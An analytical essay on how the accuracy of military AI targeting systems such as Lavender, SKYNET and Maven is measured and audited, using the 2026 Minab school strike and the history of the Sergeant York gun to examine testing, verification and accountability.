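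Rainer Rehak and Taylor Kate Woodcock conclude in their analysis of Lavender that the system violates the law of war, and they discuss that analysis with the German site netzpolitik.org in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that such programs made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Anadolu Agency's summary of Daniel's investigation, *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), reports that two days into the bombing, the chief of staff said 1,500 targets had been struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. By the 35th day the army had announced 15,000 targets struck, more than 400 a day.

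### What the 90 per cent measured

The staff reportedly drew a random sample of several hundred people from those Lavender had marked. The 90 per cent therefore measures precision, not overall accuracy. If it held for the whole list of 37,000, 3,700 people were marked by mistake.

What counted as a correct flag is much less clear. +972 Magazine describes the sample as testing "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the errors as people outside Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers, whom the law generally protects as civilians. An officer who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers in the training data. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as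 a correct flag. Suppose they checked 300 people and found 270 affiliated with Hamas, but 30 of them had only civilian jobs. Only 240 of the 300, or 80 per cent, would then be lawful targets, and the same error rate across the list would mean 7,400 mistakes.

The army's own intelligence staff supplied the ground truth, and no public account describes the evidence they used. Evidence from an informant or a captured membership list would have been independent of the program, unlike the calls and contacts that had produced the rating. It is also unclear whether the analysts knew that Lavender had marked everyone in the sample.

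Some cases must have been impossible to settle. In a hypothetical sample of 300 people, analysts might confirm 200 as militants, clear 22 and be unable to decide about 78. Leaving out the undecided cases would give a precision of 90 per cent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 67 to 93 per cent.

Sampling error is a smaller problem. With a random sample of 300 and a result of 90 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is

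1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 0.034,

or about 3.4 percentage points. On a list of 37,000, that corresponds to between roughly 2,400 and 5,000 mistakes. The margin applies only to the population that the staff sampled and only to the labels they used. A sample of 30,000 would shrink it to a third of a point without correcting a single wrong label.

### A threshold that moved

The list may also have changed after the check. A senior officer, called B. by +972 Magazine, said the number of marked people "changed all the time" because it depended on the army's threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. On days without enough targets, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times the army used a broader definition of an operative, and the program then marked police officers and civil defence staff.

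Lowering the threshold adds the program's least certain matches to the list. Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000 people, of whom 18,000 were militants, and the army then lowered the threshold until the list reached 37,000. If only half of the 17,000 new names belonged to militants, the full list would contain 10,500 mistakes, and its precision would be about 72 per cent. Officers could keep quoting 90 per cent in good faith if nobody had repeated the check. This example is hypothetical, but an auditor would need the real figures before multiplying 37,000 by any error rate.

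Even a precise list would not ensure that a bomb hit the man on it. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a marked man had given his phone to his son, his brother or someone else, and the army then bombed that person at home. A check of names in an office would miss a phone that changed hands the following week. The 90 per cent figure also does not cover the other people in the house. One officer gave the example of a home with one Hamas member and ten civilians. If ten such strikes killed everyone inside, and nine of the ten marked men were militants, nine of the 110 dead would be militants.

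B. defended the program, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, since angry and exhausted analysts also make mistakes, and a tested program could make fewer. But the public accounts don't include an error rate for analysts working without Lavender, so readers can't tell from them whether the program was an improvement. Another officer argued that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant and that the army had to accept the errors. Accepting errors makes it more important to know how often they occurred.

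### What 20 seconds could verify

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He said analysts checked the program's results more fully at first but later confirmed only that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice. The army believed the armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice suggested a mistake.

This check used real evidence and could catch a phone that had passed to a militant's wife. It could not distinguish a militant from his brother, from a police officer or from a man with the same name. If a tenth of 3,700 wrong flags led to women, the check would remove 370 of them and raise precision from 90 to about 91 per cent. In terms of the formula for human review, the check rejected almost none of the false flags that mattered. B. said that he himself contributed nothing to the process except a "stamp of approval".

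The officers said they had no duty to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the program had chosen someone, so they had no conclusion to confirm that another person had reached with care. If they had, twenty seconds might have been enough to check, for example, that the file contained two independent sources and a recent date.

At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. At an hour each, a hundred analysts would need about 46 days. That would have been a large burden on an army at war, but not an impossible one. Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that testers should evaluate the whole arrangement, including the operators, the command structure and the pace of work. The sample check reportedly measured the program's output, and the army then used the result to justify removing most of the human work around the program.

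### SKYNET and the phone users of Pakistan

Outsiders can assess a test better when they have a fuller account of it, as they did with *SKYNET* (2012). This leaked slide presentation by the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, describes a program for finding al-Qaeda couriers from the way people used their phones. The program scored about 55 million phones in Pakistan on features such as travel patterns.

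The testers had seven known couriers. They left out each in turn, trained the program on the other six and on random phone users, and checked how highly it scored the one left out. They assumed that 100,000 randomly chosen phone users were all innocent. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the program wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of these users. The testers then added training examples from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

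The table applies both rates to all 55 million phones. Purely for illustration, the last column is calculated as if 2,000 of them belonged to couriers and the program found half.

| False alarm rate | Wrong flags among 100,000 test phones | Wrong flags among 55 million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 180 | 99,000 | 1% |
| 0.008% | 8 | 4,400 | 19% |

Lavender's claimed precision implies a false alarm rate similar to SKYNET's. If Lavender marked 33,300 militants and 3,700 other people in a population of 2.3 million, it wrongly flagged about 0.16 per cent of the non-militants. In Gaza, that rate would be consistent with 90 per cent precision because militants would make up more than one in a hundred residents. In Pakistan, a program with almost the same rate would flag far more innocent people than couriers. In *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*,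 Grothoff and Porup (2016) report a related point from George Danezis, a computer scientist at University College London. He said SKYNET would make fewer mistakes if analysts applied it only to people already close to known suspects.

Patrick Ball, a statistician who has testified about war crimes, told Grothoff and Porup that there were too few known terrorists to train or test the model. He said the assessment was "ridiculously optimistic" if the NSA had tested the model on the same records used to train it. The slides show that the testers held out each courier, but do not make clear whether the innocent users in the test were also used to train the model. Ball later told SC Magazine that the algorithm itself was good but the training data was unrepresentative and the validation inadequate.

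With only seven couriers in the test, any estimate is imprecise. If the program found four of them, the share it would find among similar couriers could be from about 18 to 90 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Grothoff and Porup add that the seven came from one known cluster while the other people in the test were random strangers, so the test may have been easier than the real search. A courier from another network, with other habits, might not resemble the seven.

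The NSA also checked how many of the highest-scoring phones it was already monitoring. With the better version, it was already monitoring six of the top 100, which the slides present as 46 times better than chance. But monitoring a phone does not show that its owner is a courier, so this test partly measured agreement with the agency's earlier suspicions. The Lavender check may have had the same flaw. SKYNET gave one of its highest scores to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who travelled to interview insurgents. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda and present him as a successful find.

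The figure of 99,000 is a count of wrong flags, not deaths, and nobody outside the government knows whether SKYNET led to any killing. The slides describe the results as preliminary, and Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* notes that the agency may since have refined or abandoned the method. A security researcher told SC Magazine that the program was probably advisory, with analysts making the final decisions.

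### The records an auditor would need

The public record on Lavender has much less information than the SKYNET slides, from which statisticians could learn the number of known couriers, the size of the test and the assumption behind its labels.

| Record | What it would show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| The sampled names, with the date, threshold and method of selection | Whether the 90% applies to the later lists | Officers' accounts of a random sample of "several hundred" |
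| Instructions to the checkers and every verdict, including undecided cases | What counted as correct | The phrase "affiliation with Hamas" |
| The evidence behind each verdict | Whether the check was independent of the program | Nothing |
| Training data and labels | Whether civilian employees counted as militants | One officer's description |
| A daily log of thresholds and numbers marked | How far the list changed after the check | The peak of about 37,000 |
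| Review times, rejections and reasons | Whether analysts examined targets independently | Officers' testimony and the army's summary of its directives |
| Strike records that connect each flag to the people killed | Whether the marked man was there, and who else died | Casualty figures that do not identify Lavender's flags |

Even a rough count of the rejections from the voice check would give an estimate of mistaken identity that did not depend on anyone's definition of a militant. If phones passed to men and women in a household about equally often, then for every woman the analysts heard, roughly one wrong man would have passed the check. The real ratio might be different, since B.'s examples were all men.

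If the army kept the old scores, outside auditors could repeat the sample check. They would draw several hundred names at each threshold the army had used and, without knowing the scores, judge each one on evidence that Lavender never saw, such as captured membership or pay records. Some cases would remain undecided because witnesses have died or records have burned, and the auditors would have to report how many. Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that such systems can operate within the law. At that stage, an auditor could still interview a marked man's neighbours, and the army could still take him off the list.

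## Project Maven and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, in the south-east of the country, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Anonymous officials have told reporters that the missiles were American and that a military database still listed the school as part of a naval base. American forces were planning attacks with the Maven Smart System, which can cut hours of work on a target to minutes, and many people suspected that artificial intelligence had picked the school. The public evidence neither confirms this nor rules it out.

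### How Maven grew

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone video. Google was an early partner, and the project became notorious in 2018 when Google employees walked out over it. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the Pentagon has used machine vision in its targeting since 2021, and has used it to identify targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

Image recognition is now one part of a much larger product. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes Palantir's Maven Smart System as a platform that brings data from many sources onto one screen. It has tools for tracking objects, ranking plans of attack, matching weapons to targets, estimating damage to the surroundings and assessing strikes afterwards. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, calls it "Google Earth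 for war". White dots on its map give details of what is at each location and which side it belongs to. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in March that the system had combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications in Iran and generated plans of attack for the units best placed to carry them out.

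Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, were added to Maven more recently. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, scans and summarises documents for Maven's users.

A site can therefore appear on an officer's screen because a vision program labelled a shape in an image, a person entered the site in a database years ago, or a language model extracted it from many reports. These methods fail differently, and an accuracy figure for one does not apply to the others.

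### The detection figures

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven concern image recognition and come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a repost of a Military Times article, repeats these figures.

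It matters whether the 60 per cent is Maven's precision, meaning the share of its labels that are correct, or the share of real targets that it finds. Missing a tank is a problem for the army, but marking a bus as a tank endangers the people on it. The comparison with analysts also leaves out volume, since a program that is less accurate than a person on each image may still be useful if it can examine a thousand times as many. Neither figure measures the accuracy of an analyst checking Maven's labels, which is how the Pentagon says it uses the system.

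Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, gave a baseline accuracy of 30 to 60 per cent for military AI in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. She said that targeting with such accuracy is not very different from indiscriminate targeting. She did not name her source in the interview, and her range is close enough to the older Maven figures that it may come from the same data. Image recognition has improved since 2024 and Maven may now be much more accurate, but the more recent official statements about it mostly describe its speed.

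### A test with another sensor

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program did well at first, when its data came from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. On this data it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, but its stated confidence was 90 per cent.

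A missile on its launcher has a recognisable length, height and outline from the side, but from above it may look like a narrow strip on a rectangle. A program trained only on side views has nothing to match that strip with. Mary Cummings, whose proposal for certifying weapons was discussed earlier, calls such programs brittle. Armed forces are especially prone to the problem because they may have many images of an enemy missile from one angle and hardly any from others. Some developers fill the gap with artificial images. The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles at once, so it cannot show which change did the most harm.

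Simpson was more worried by the software's confidence scores than by its errors. The scores were so badly calibrated that if a unit had set the software to hold back anything below 85 per cent, it would have held back almost nothing. The scores would also have misled operators about where to spend their time, because they have less reason to check a label with a score of 90.

### The building in Minab

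The Shajareh Tayyebeh school was one of more than 30 schools of that name for families with ties to the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, or to other state institutions. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that some pupils were the children of officers at the base next door and others were local children, in a city whose people are mostly Baluch, a minority the state often represses. The building had once belonged to the base. Its change of use left traces visible in satellite images, but American records barely reflected them.

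| When | At the site | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A wall and separate entrances cut the building off from the base | A military facility |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth | No change |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings are visible | No change |
| 2019 | In use as a school | An analyst notes the changes in a separate tool |
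| 2022 | More walls separate a clinic from the other buildings | No change in the target database |
| 28 February 2026 | The strike | Still a military facility |

The dates come from an Amnesty International analysis reported by Air Force Times, a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and a Bloomberg investigation published in September and based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) describes Bloomberg's findings in detail, but its headline overstates them. The school also had its own website, and Albergotti mentions that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

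The official target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs it and is years behind schedule in replacing it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg, says that the analyst recorded the 2019 observation in a tool with no link to MIDB. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it either. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. Outdated entries were not unusual, since some American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

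### The last chances to catch it

The compound was a "deliberate" target, meaning planners had chosen it long before the war. According to Albergotti's sources, it was probably on a list that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, had compiled over decades and that military lawyers examined. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have requested a software comparison of old and new satellite images, but nobody has established whether they did.

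Target vetting, the check on the underlying intelligence, is a normal step in the NATO targeting cycle. The Decoder reports that vetting is optional in the American system and that it is unclear whether Central Command used it here. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. By Shoker and Dorsey's count, they struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, which is roughly a third of the opening pace. If a fresh check of each target had taken an hour, about 63 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in two working days. That is a sizeable team, but the United States chose the date of the attack and so could have allowed time for the checks.

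The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that three sources told CNN that people had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. By contrast, Bloomberg's sources, according to Erfan, said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on Minab, but it did not.

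Both accounts could be true. The platform CNN described may not be Maven, or the alerts may have flagged only the age of an entry, while staff were relying on the software to detect that this particular entry was wrong. Many entries that day were probably old, and a warning that appears beside hundreds of targets is easy to dismiss. But whether staff received a warning affects who was at fault, because overriding one is a decision.

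### What is confirmed and what is not

| Question | Officials on the record | Sources speaking to reporters | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hit the school | The attack "correlated" with US strikes on the base | American Tomahawk missiles | How many missiles hit the school |
| Why | The inquiry is "complex" because the school stood on an active missile base | An outdated entry and a 2019 note that never reached it | Who last checked the entry, and when |
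| Maven's part | AI tools help to sift data, and people make the final decisions | Staff used it to build and vet target lists in minutes | Whether it proposed or ranked the school |
| Claude's part | Claude is in use through Maven | It summarised documents; some reports say it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day | Whether it processed anything about Minab |
| The final review | Nothing | People ignored warnings about old intelligence | Whether vetting took place |

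The incident file of Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm, contains the word "correlated". In testimony in May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the inquiry "complex". President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). More than three months earlier, The New York Times (2026) had reported a preliminary finding of American responsibility. In March, more than 120 House Democrats and 46 senators asked the Pentagon about the strike. The House Democrats asked in their letter whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and the public record still contains no answer.

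The inquiry began in March under a general from outside Central Command, who submitted findings in April. CNN, as relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, reported that Central Command then limited access to the interviews to a few officers and that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the Defense Intelligence Agency's usual full review of the strike. One source said the review could not run alongside the independent inquiry. Another linked the delay to events in 2025, when the agency's assessment of earlier strikes on Iran contradicted the president and its director lost his job.

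In July more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings within a week. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had said he would release the report "when the appropriate time is right". On 15 October Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to hold the report until after the November elections (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). It had still not been released in early December. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

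### Counting the dead

| Source | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Hospital doctors on the first day, by a resident's account to Associated Press | At least 108, probably an undercount |
| Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026) | 156 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 |
| NPR, on the site of Michigan Public (2026) | At least 165 |
| Iranian state media in the first days | 168 |
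| Iranian state media, as Egypt Independent quotes them | 182 (168 children and 14 adults) |
| Iranian officials, by Stewart and Ali's account | More than 175 |

Airwars has the best-documented figure because its researchers spent months identifying the dead by name. They identified 157 people, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger and 34 were adults, including 26 staff and five parents. The count of 182 includes 168 children, 45 more than Airwars could name. The number 168 first circulated as a total, and it may have become a count of children through repetition. Iran's government made the number a symbol, and footballers wore it on pins at the World Cup. An exact total may never be possible, because relatives risked punishment for talking to foreign media and the explosions left many bodies unrecognisable.

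### A correct location and a wrong status

In the Air Force test, the program misjudged what was in an image. At Minab, the missiles seem to have hit the building that planners had chosen. The planners knew its location to within metres but were wrong about what it had become. Of Sari's four parts of verification, individuation succeeded, because the missiles struck the object on the list. The failures were in gathering current information and in asking how reliable the old information was. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was nearly the reverse, since its planners knew what they wanted to destroy but had the wrong address.

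None of the usual accuracy figures would have revealed the mistake. A vision program that labelled the school "building" with 99 per cent confidence would have been right. The 60 per cent figure for Maven's detections did not apply to a fixed site that people had entered by hand. The missile's precision, in the sense of how closely it hits its aim point, made matters worse.

The relevant figure is the share of database entries that are still true, and even a very high share can be unsafe. Suppose one in a thousand listed military sites passes to civilian use each year and nobody corrects the record. After seven years the database would still be about 99.3 per cent accurate, but a day with 1,000 strikes would include about seven on sites that were no longer military.

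An outsider could measure this error much more easily than Lavender's, because a building's use is often visible in commercial satellite images and public listings and can be checked without the army's own intelligence. At that rate, auditors who compared 400 randomly chosen entries with recent images would expect to find two or three wrong ones. They would not need to understand any algorithm, but they would need the target list, which armed forces guard closely. An internal auditor could do the same work without that difficulty, and could start with the oldest entries.

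### Institutions or software

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who compiled and checked the target list. They say Maven's AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, not with sites that have been on a list for years. They think software would have been less likely than people to make this mistake, because it could have compared images or found the school online. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues that the Pentagon's process for selecting targets was deeply flawed whether or not AI was part of it. RUSI's writers also call the strike a human error, though they think AI tools almost certainly had some role in planning it.

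This explains the origin of the mistake well. The building had become a school by about 2016, before Project Maven existed, and the record stayed wrong through years of unhurried reviews. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill its posts.

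*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which also draws on Bloomberg, reports that officials familiar with the inquiry listed old intelligence, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI among the failures. No known evidence shows that anyone accepted a false statement from Maven. The reported mistake was treating the absence of an alert as a sign that a person or system had checked.

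That assumption can lead staff to underestimate the risk of error tenfold. Suppose 7 entries in 1,000 are out of date. If a program catches nine in ten of them, an entry that passes without an alert has about one chance in 1,400 of being wrong. If the program does not check for outdated entries at all, the chance is about one in 140, and staff cannot tell from the screen which case applies.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. That may well describe its contract accurately. But after the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags what human reviewers missed. So such a check was possible, and some of the staff seem to have believed they already had it.

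Khlaaf draws a harsher conclusion, that armed forces use AI systems to "launder accountability", because nobody can trace afterwards whether a recommendation came from the machine. She is right about tracing, and a log of what Maven displayed about the school, and to whom, would do much to settle the argument. But calling the strike an AI error would also obscure the responsibility of the officers who chose the pace, the list and the checks. The institutional account seems closer to the truth, but the software also mattered because it made a pace of 1,000 targets a day practicable. At that pace, the command needed a check that did not depend on someone having time to look into a target.

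Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. An internet search is clearly feasible, at least for a fixed building on a list that planners had kept for years. Shoker and Dorsey add that better technology can raise the legal standard, because an army must make the checks it is able to make.

### Fewer people to check, and a faster tool

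In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and later hired about 166 people to carry it out. At Congress's direction, it also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. A study of more than 2,000 incidents, cited by Crootof, found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

Hegseth cut these staff by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Erfan. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The centre had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine at the end of that year, according to the Pentagon's annual report, which Shoker and Dorsey cite. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the centre's work on updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and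 other protected sites.

The missing staff might not have saved the school. Bryant also said that people at the Pentagon already knew the no-strike list was out of date, and the wrong entry had gone uncorrected for more than two years while the larger staff was being built up or was at work. But a team of ten in the headquarters that ran the war would have had a reason to look for schools near the bases on its list, and looking would have been enough in this case.

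Before the war, the shrinking centre had helped build software for the same job. The Pentagon says in its report that the centre developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant called AskSage, which cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified this. They also ask why the armed forces were not already using such tools if they protect civilians.

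A 97 per cent time saving would cut an hour's check to less than two minutes. If the quick check were as good as the slow one, that would remove the main excuse for skipping it. The figure does not measure quality, however, and a check can be fast because it finds very little. Testers could measure quality by mixing converted buildings that still have old military entries into a set of ordinary targets, then comparing how many of those buildings people find with and without the tool.

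### Language models without a targeting test

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, argue that militaries have adopted language models for targeting much faster than anyone has tested them for that use. AI companies set most of their own safety standards, and the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover the law of war or military decision support. Laws tend to copy the companies' priorities. For example, a bill in Illinois requires evaluations of "catastrophic risks", a category that has usually meant risks such as cyberattacks and biological or nuclear weapons.

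They also criticize the conditions in which models are tested. Developers mostly run their models on fixed sets of questions to compare them with competitors' models. These tests don't include a tired officer, a queue of targets or a superior who wants an answer. A general score for reasoning or translation is weak evidence of how often a model will omit the one sentence in a file that should have stopped an attack. Companies also often train models to keep users engaged, which can encourage people to defer to them.

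Khlaaf cites an Associated Press investigation for an example from Gaza. Israeli forces used a language model on intercepted Arabic, and it confused a word for something like "payment" with "payload". The mistake put people on a target list, but someone caught it. A targeting-specific test would measure how often such mistakes happen and how often nobody catches them.

For documents, testers could assemble 300 files that each contain an old entry for a military site and one recent sign of civilian use, then count how many of the model's summaries omit that sign. If none did, testers could be 95 per cent confident that the true omission rate for such files was below about 1 per cent. They could then give the same summaries to officers, with only as much time as the officers would have in a war, and count how many attacks they stop. Even a perfect result would not have been enough at Minab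 if the model had no access to the tool that held the 2019 note.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The strike came days after a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon became public. According to Crootof, the company told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for use with autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Claude Gov, the version for defence work, a supply-chain risk. Crootof considers the label a punishment meant partly to deter other companies. Removing the model has been slow because Anthropic was the first AI company to deploy its model on classified systems and, according to RUSI, removal involves people and knowledge as well as software.

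The two sides disagreed about how reliable a model is and also about who decides what it may do. One can reasonably argue that a supplier should not dictate how an elected government's armed forces use what they have bought. Crootof answers that Anthropic was simply warning a customer that a product was unfit for a purpose. Contractors normally have strong incentives to praise their products and are protected from liability when those products fail in war, so Crootof treats the warning as strong evidence that generative AI is far too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

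A statement against one's own interest deserves some weight, but Shoker and Dorsey observe that companies also gain in reputation by announcing limits, and that these "red lines" set a low bar. A rule about weapons that fire without a person does not cover software that helps people choose targets, which is how Claude was already being used. Anthropic's limit would have changed nothing at Minab, where people reviewed the list and approved the attack. Neither Crootof nor Shoker and Dorsey give a figure for how often Claude is wrong when it summarises intelligence. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether Claude, which Anthropic considers too unreliable for autonomous weapons, is reliable enough to prepare the file an officer uses to make a decision.

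## The Sergeant York gun and the US office for independent weapons testing

Since 1983 the Pentagon has had an office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose job is to find out whether new weapons work in combat-like conditions and to tell Congress. Congress created it after a series of scandals, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that the Army was already buying. The gun met most of its specifications in its manufacturer's tests, but the new office judged it ineffective in simulated combat.

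### The gun's early tests

The Sergeant York had a three-man crew and two radar-directed 40 mm guns on a tank chassis. It was supposed to keep up with the Army's tanks and shoot down helicopters and attack aircraft. To get the gun quickly, the Army planned to leave two competing contractors largely alone for 29 months. It signed a production contract in May 1981, with important durability tests still to come.

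Connor (1984), an official at the GAO, Congress's audit office, told a Senate committee that a check begun in November 1981 showed the winning contractor had not corrected earlier faults. Connor added that the Army then cancelled a seven-month reliability test because the prototypes were not fit for its testers to use, and that the project manager and the contractor ran a smaller test together instead. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) urged the Army to demonstrate the gun's reliability before taking up an option for two more years of production.

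By 1984 the results looked better. The contractor judged that a production gun met 18 of 26 specifications, with three unmet or partly met and five awaiting analysis. That count gives every specification equal weight, but those still open included classifying targets with the search radar, reacting quickly enough, and hitting aircraft that were not manoeuvring, which are a large part of what an anti-aircraft gun is for.

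Some of the defence secretary's staff doubted that the gun would work in battle, so he ordered an extra test. For five days at Fort Bliss, Texas, three guns searched for, tracked and fired at targets. They handled several air targets at once, even with some jamming. But they were unreliable, and they had trouble keeping up with M60 tanks and coping with jamming at longer distances.

The reports to Congress left out much of this kind of detail. For one earlier test, the Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles. It fired about 3,600 rounds because time ran out, and drove less than 300 miles because parts of the gun kept failing. In its data sheet for Congress, the Army mentioned only that there had been fewer "events" than planned. Connor also found that several Army groups each reported their own results and nobody was responsible for combining them.

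### Disputed conditions and the cancellation

The conditions at Fort Bliss were unfair to the gun in some ways and generous in others. The Army was at first reluctant to call the exercise an operational test, because the exercise lacked fully trained troops, settled tactics and proper spares. But the manufacturer maintained and repaired the guns and helped to process the data, so it was involved in both the gun's performance and the scoring. In a later test, according to congressional investigators cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Shooting Down a Loser*, the gun's sensors were specially programmed to zero in on a particular feature. Such programming makes finding a target much easier than it would be in combat.

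Time reported in 1985 that Congress would continue funding the programme only if Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, certified that the gun met its contract specifications. The new test office monitored the next round of tests. Its director, Jack Krings, concluded that the gun, as tested, "was not operationally effective" in protecting friendly forces in simulated combat.

Weinberger cancelled the gun on 27 August 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Drops Gun After Seven Years and $1.8 Billion* (1985), the Army had planned to spend another $3 billion on it. His reason, quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985), was that the gun offered only "marginal improvements" over existing weapons and was not worth the extra cost. This is a milder criticism than saying the gun could not hit anything.

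The gun may even have come close to meeting its contract. *The US M247 Sergeant York DIVAD SPAAG History*, on the hobby site TankNutDave, reports that it met about 87 per cent of its contract requirements, failing 22 of 163, in production tests from December 1984 to May 1985. The site is a weak source for the exact numbers. But a weapon can meet most of its contract requirements and still do badly in combat if the contract lists the wrong ones, or if a few failures matter more than all the passes. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, likewise says that operational tests are meant to show whether a weapon is useful in combat, beyond meeting its specifications.

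Two stories about the gun are better known than any of these results. In one, its radar mistook a latrine's extractor fan for a helicopter. The story dates back at least to the gun's cancellation, when the Christian Science Monitor's *Scrapping the York gun* joked that the gun had been more of a threat to latrines than to aircraft, but a joke in an editorial doesn't establish what the radar did. In the other, told much later by Defense Media Network, a gun swung towards an audience that included members of Congress, and several people suffered minor injuries as they ran for cover. Neither story appears in Connor's testimony. There is better evidence that the gun broke down, was slow, was vulnerable to jamming, and had trouble hitting even a hovering helicopter, which Time's *Son of the Sergeant York* reports from field tests.

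### What the test office can do

The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the office, according to a letter from members of the House and Senate armed services committees published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The president appoints its director, a civilian, and the Senate confirms the choice. Under Section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code, the director reports directly to the defence secretary, without going through the officials who buy weapons. The director may see any Pentagon records and data they consider necessary, and may send observers to tests. The director also sends Congress a report every year. If it is classified, Congress must receive an unclassified version at the same time.

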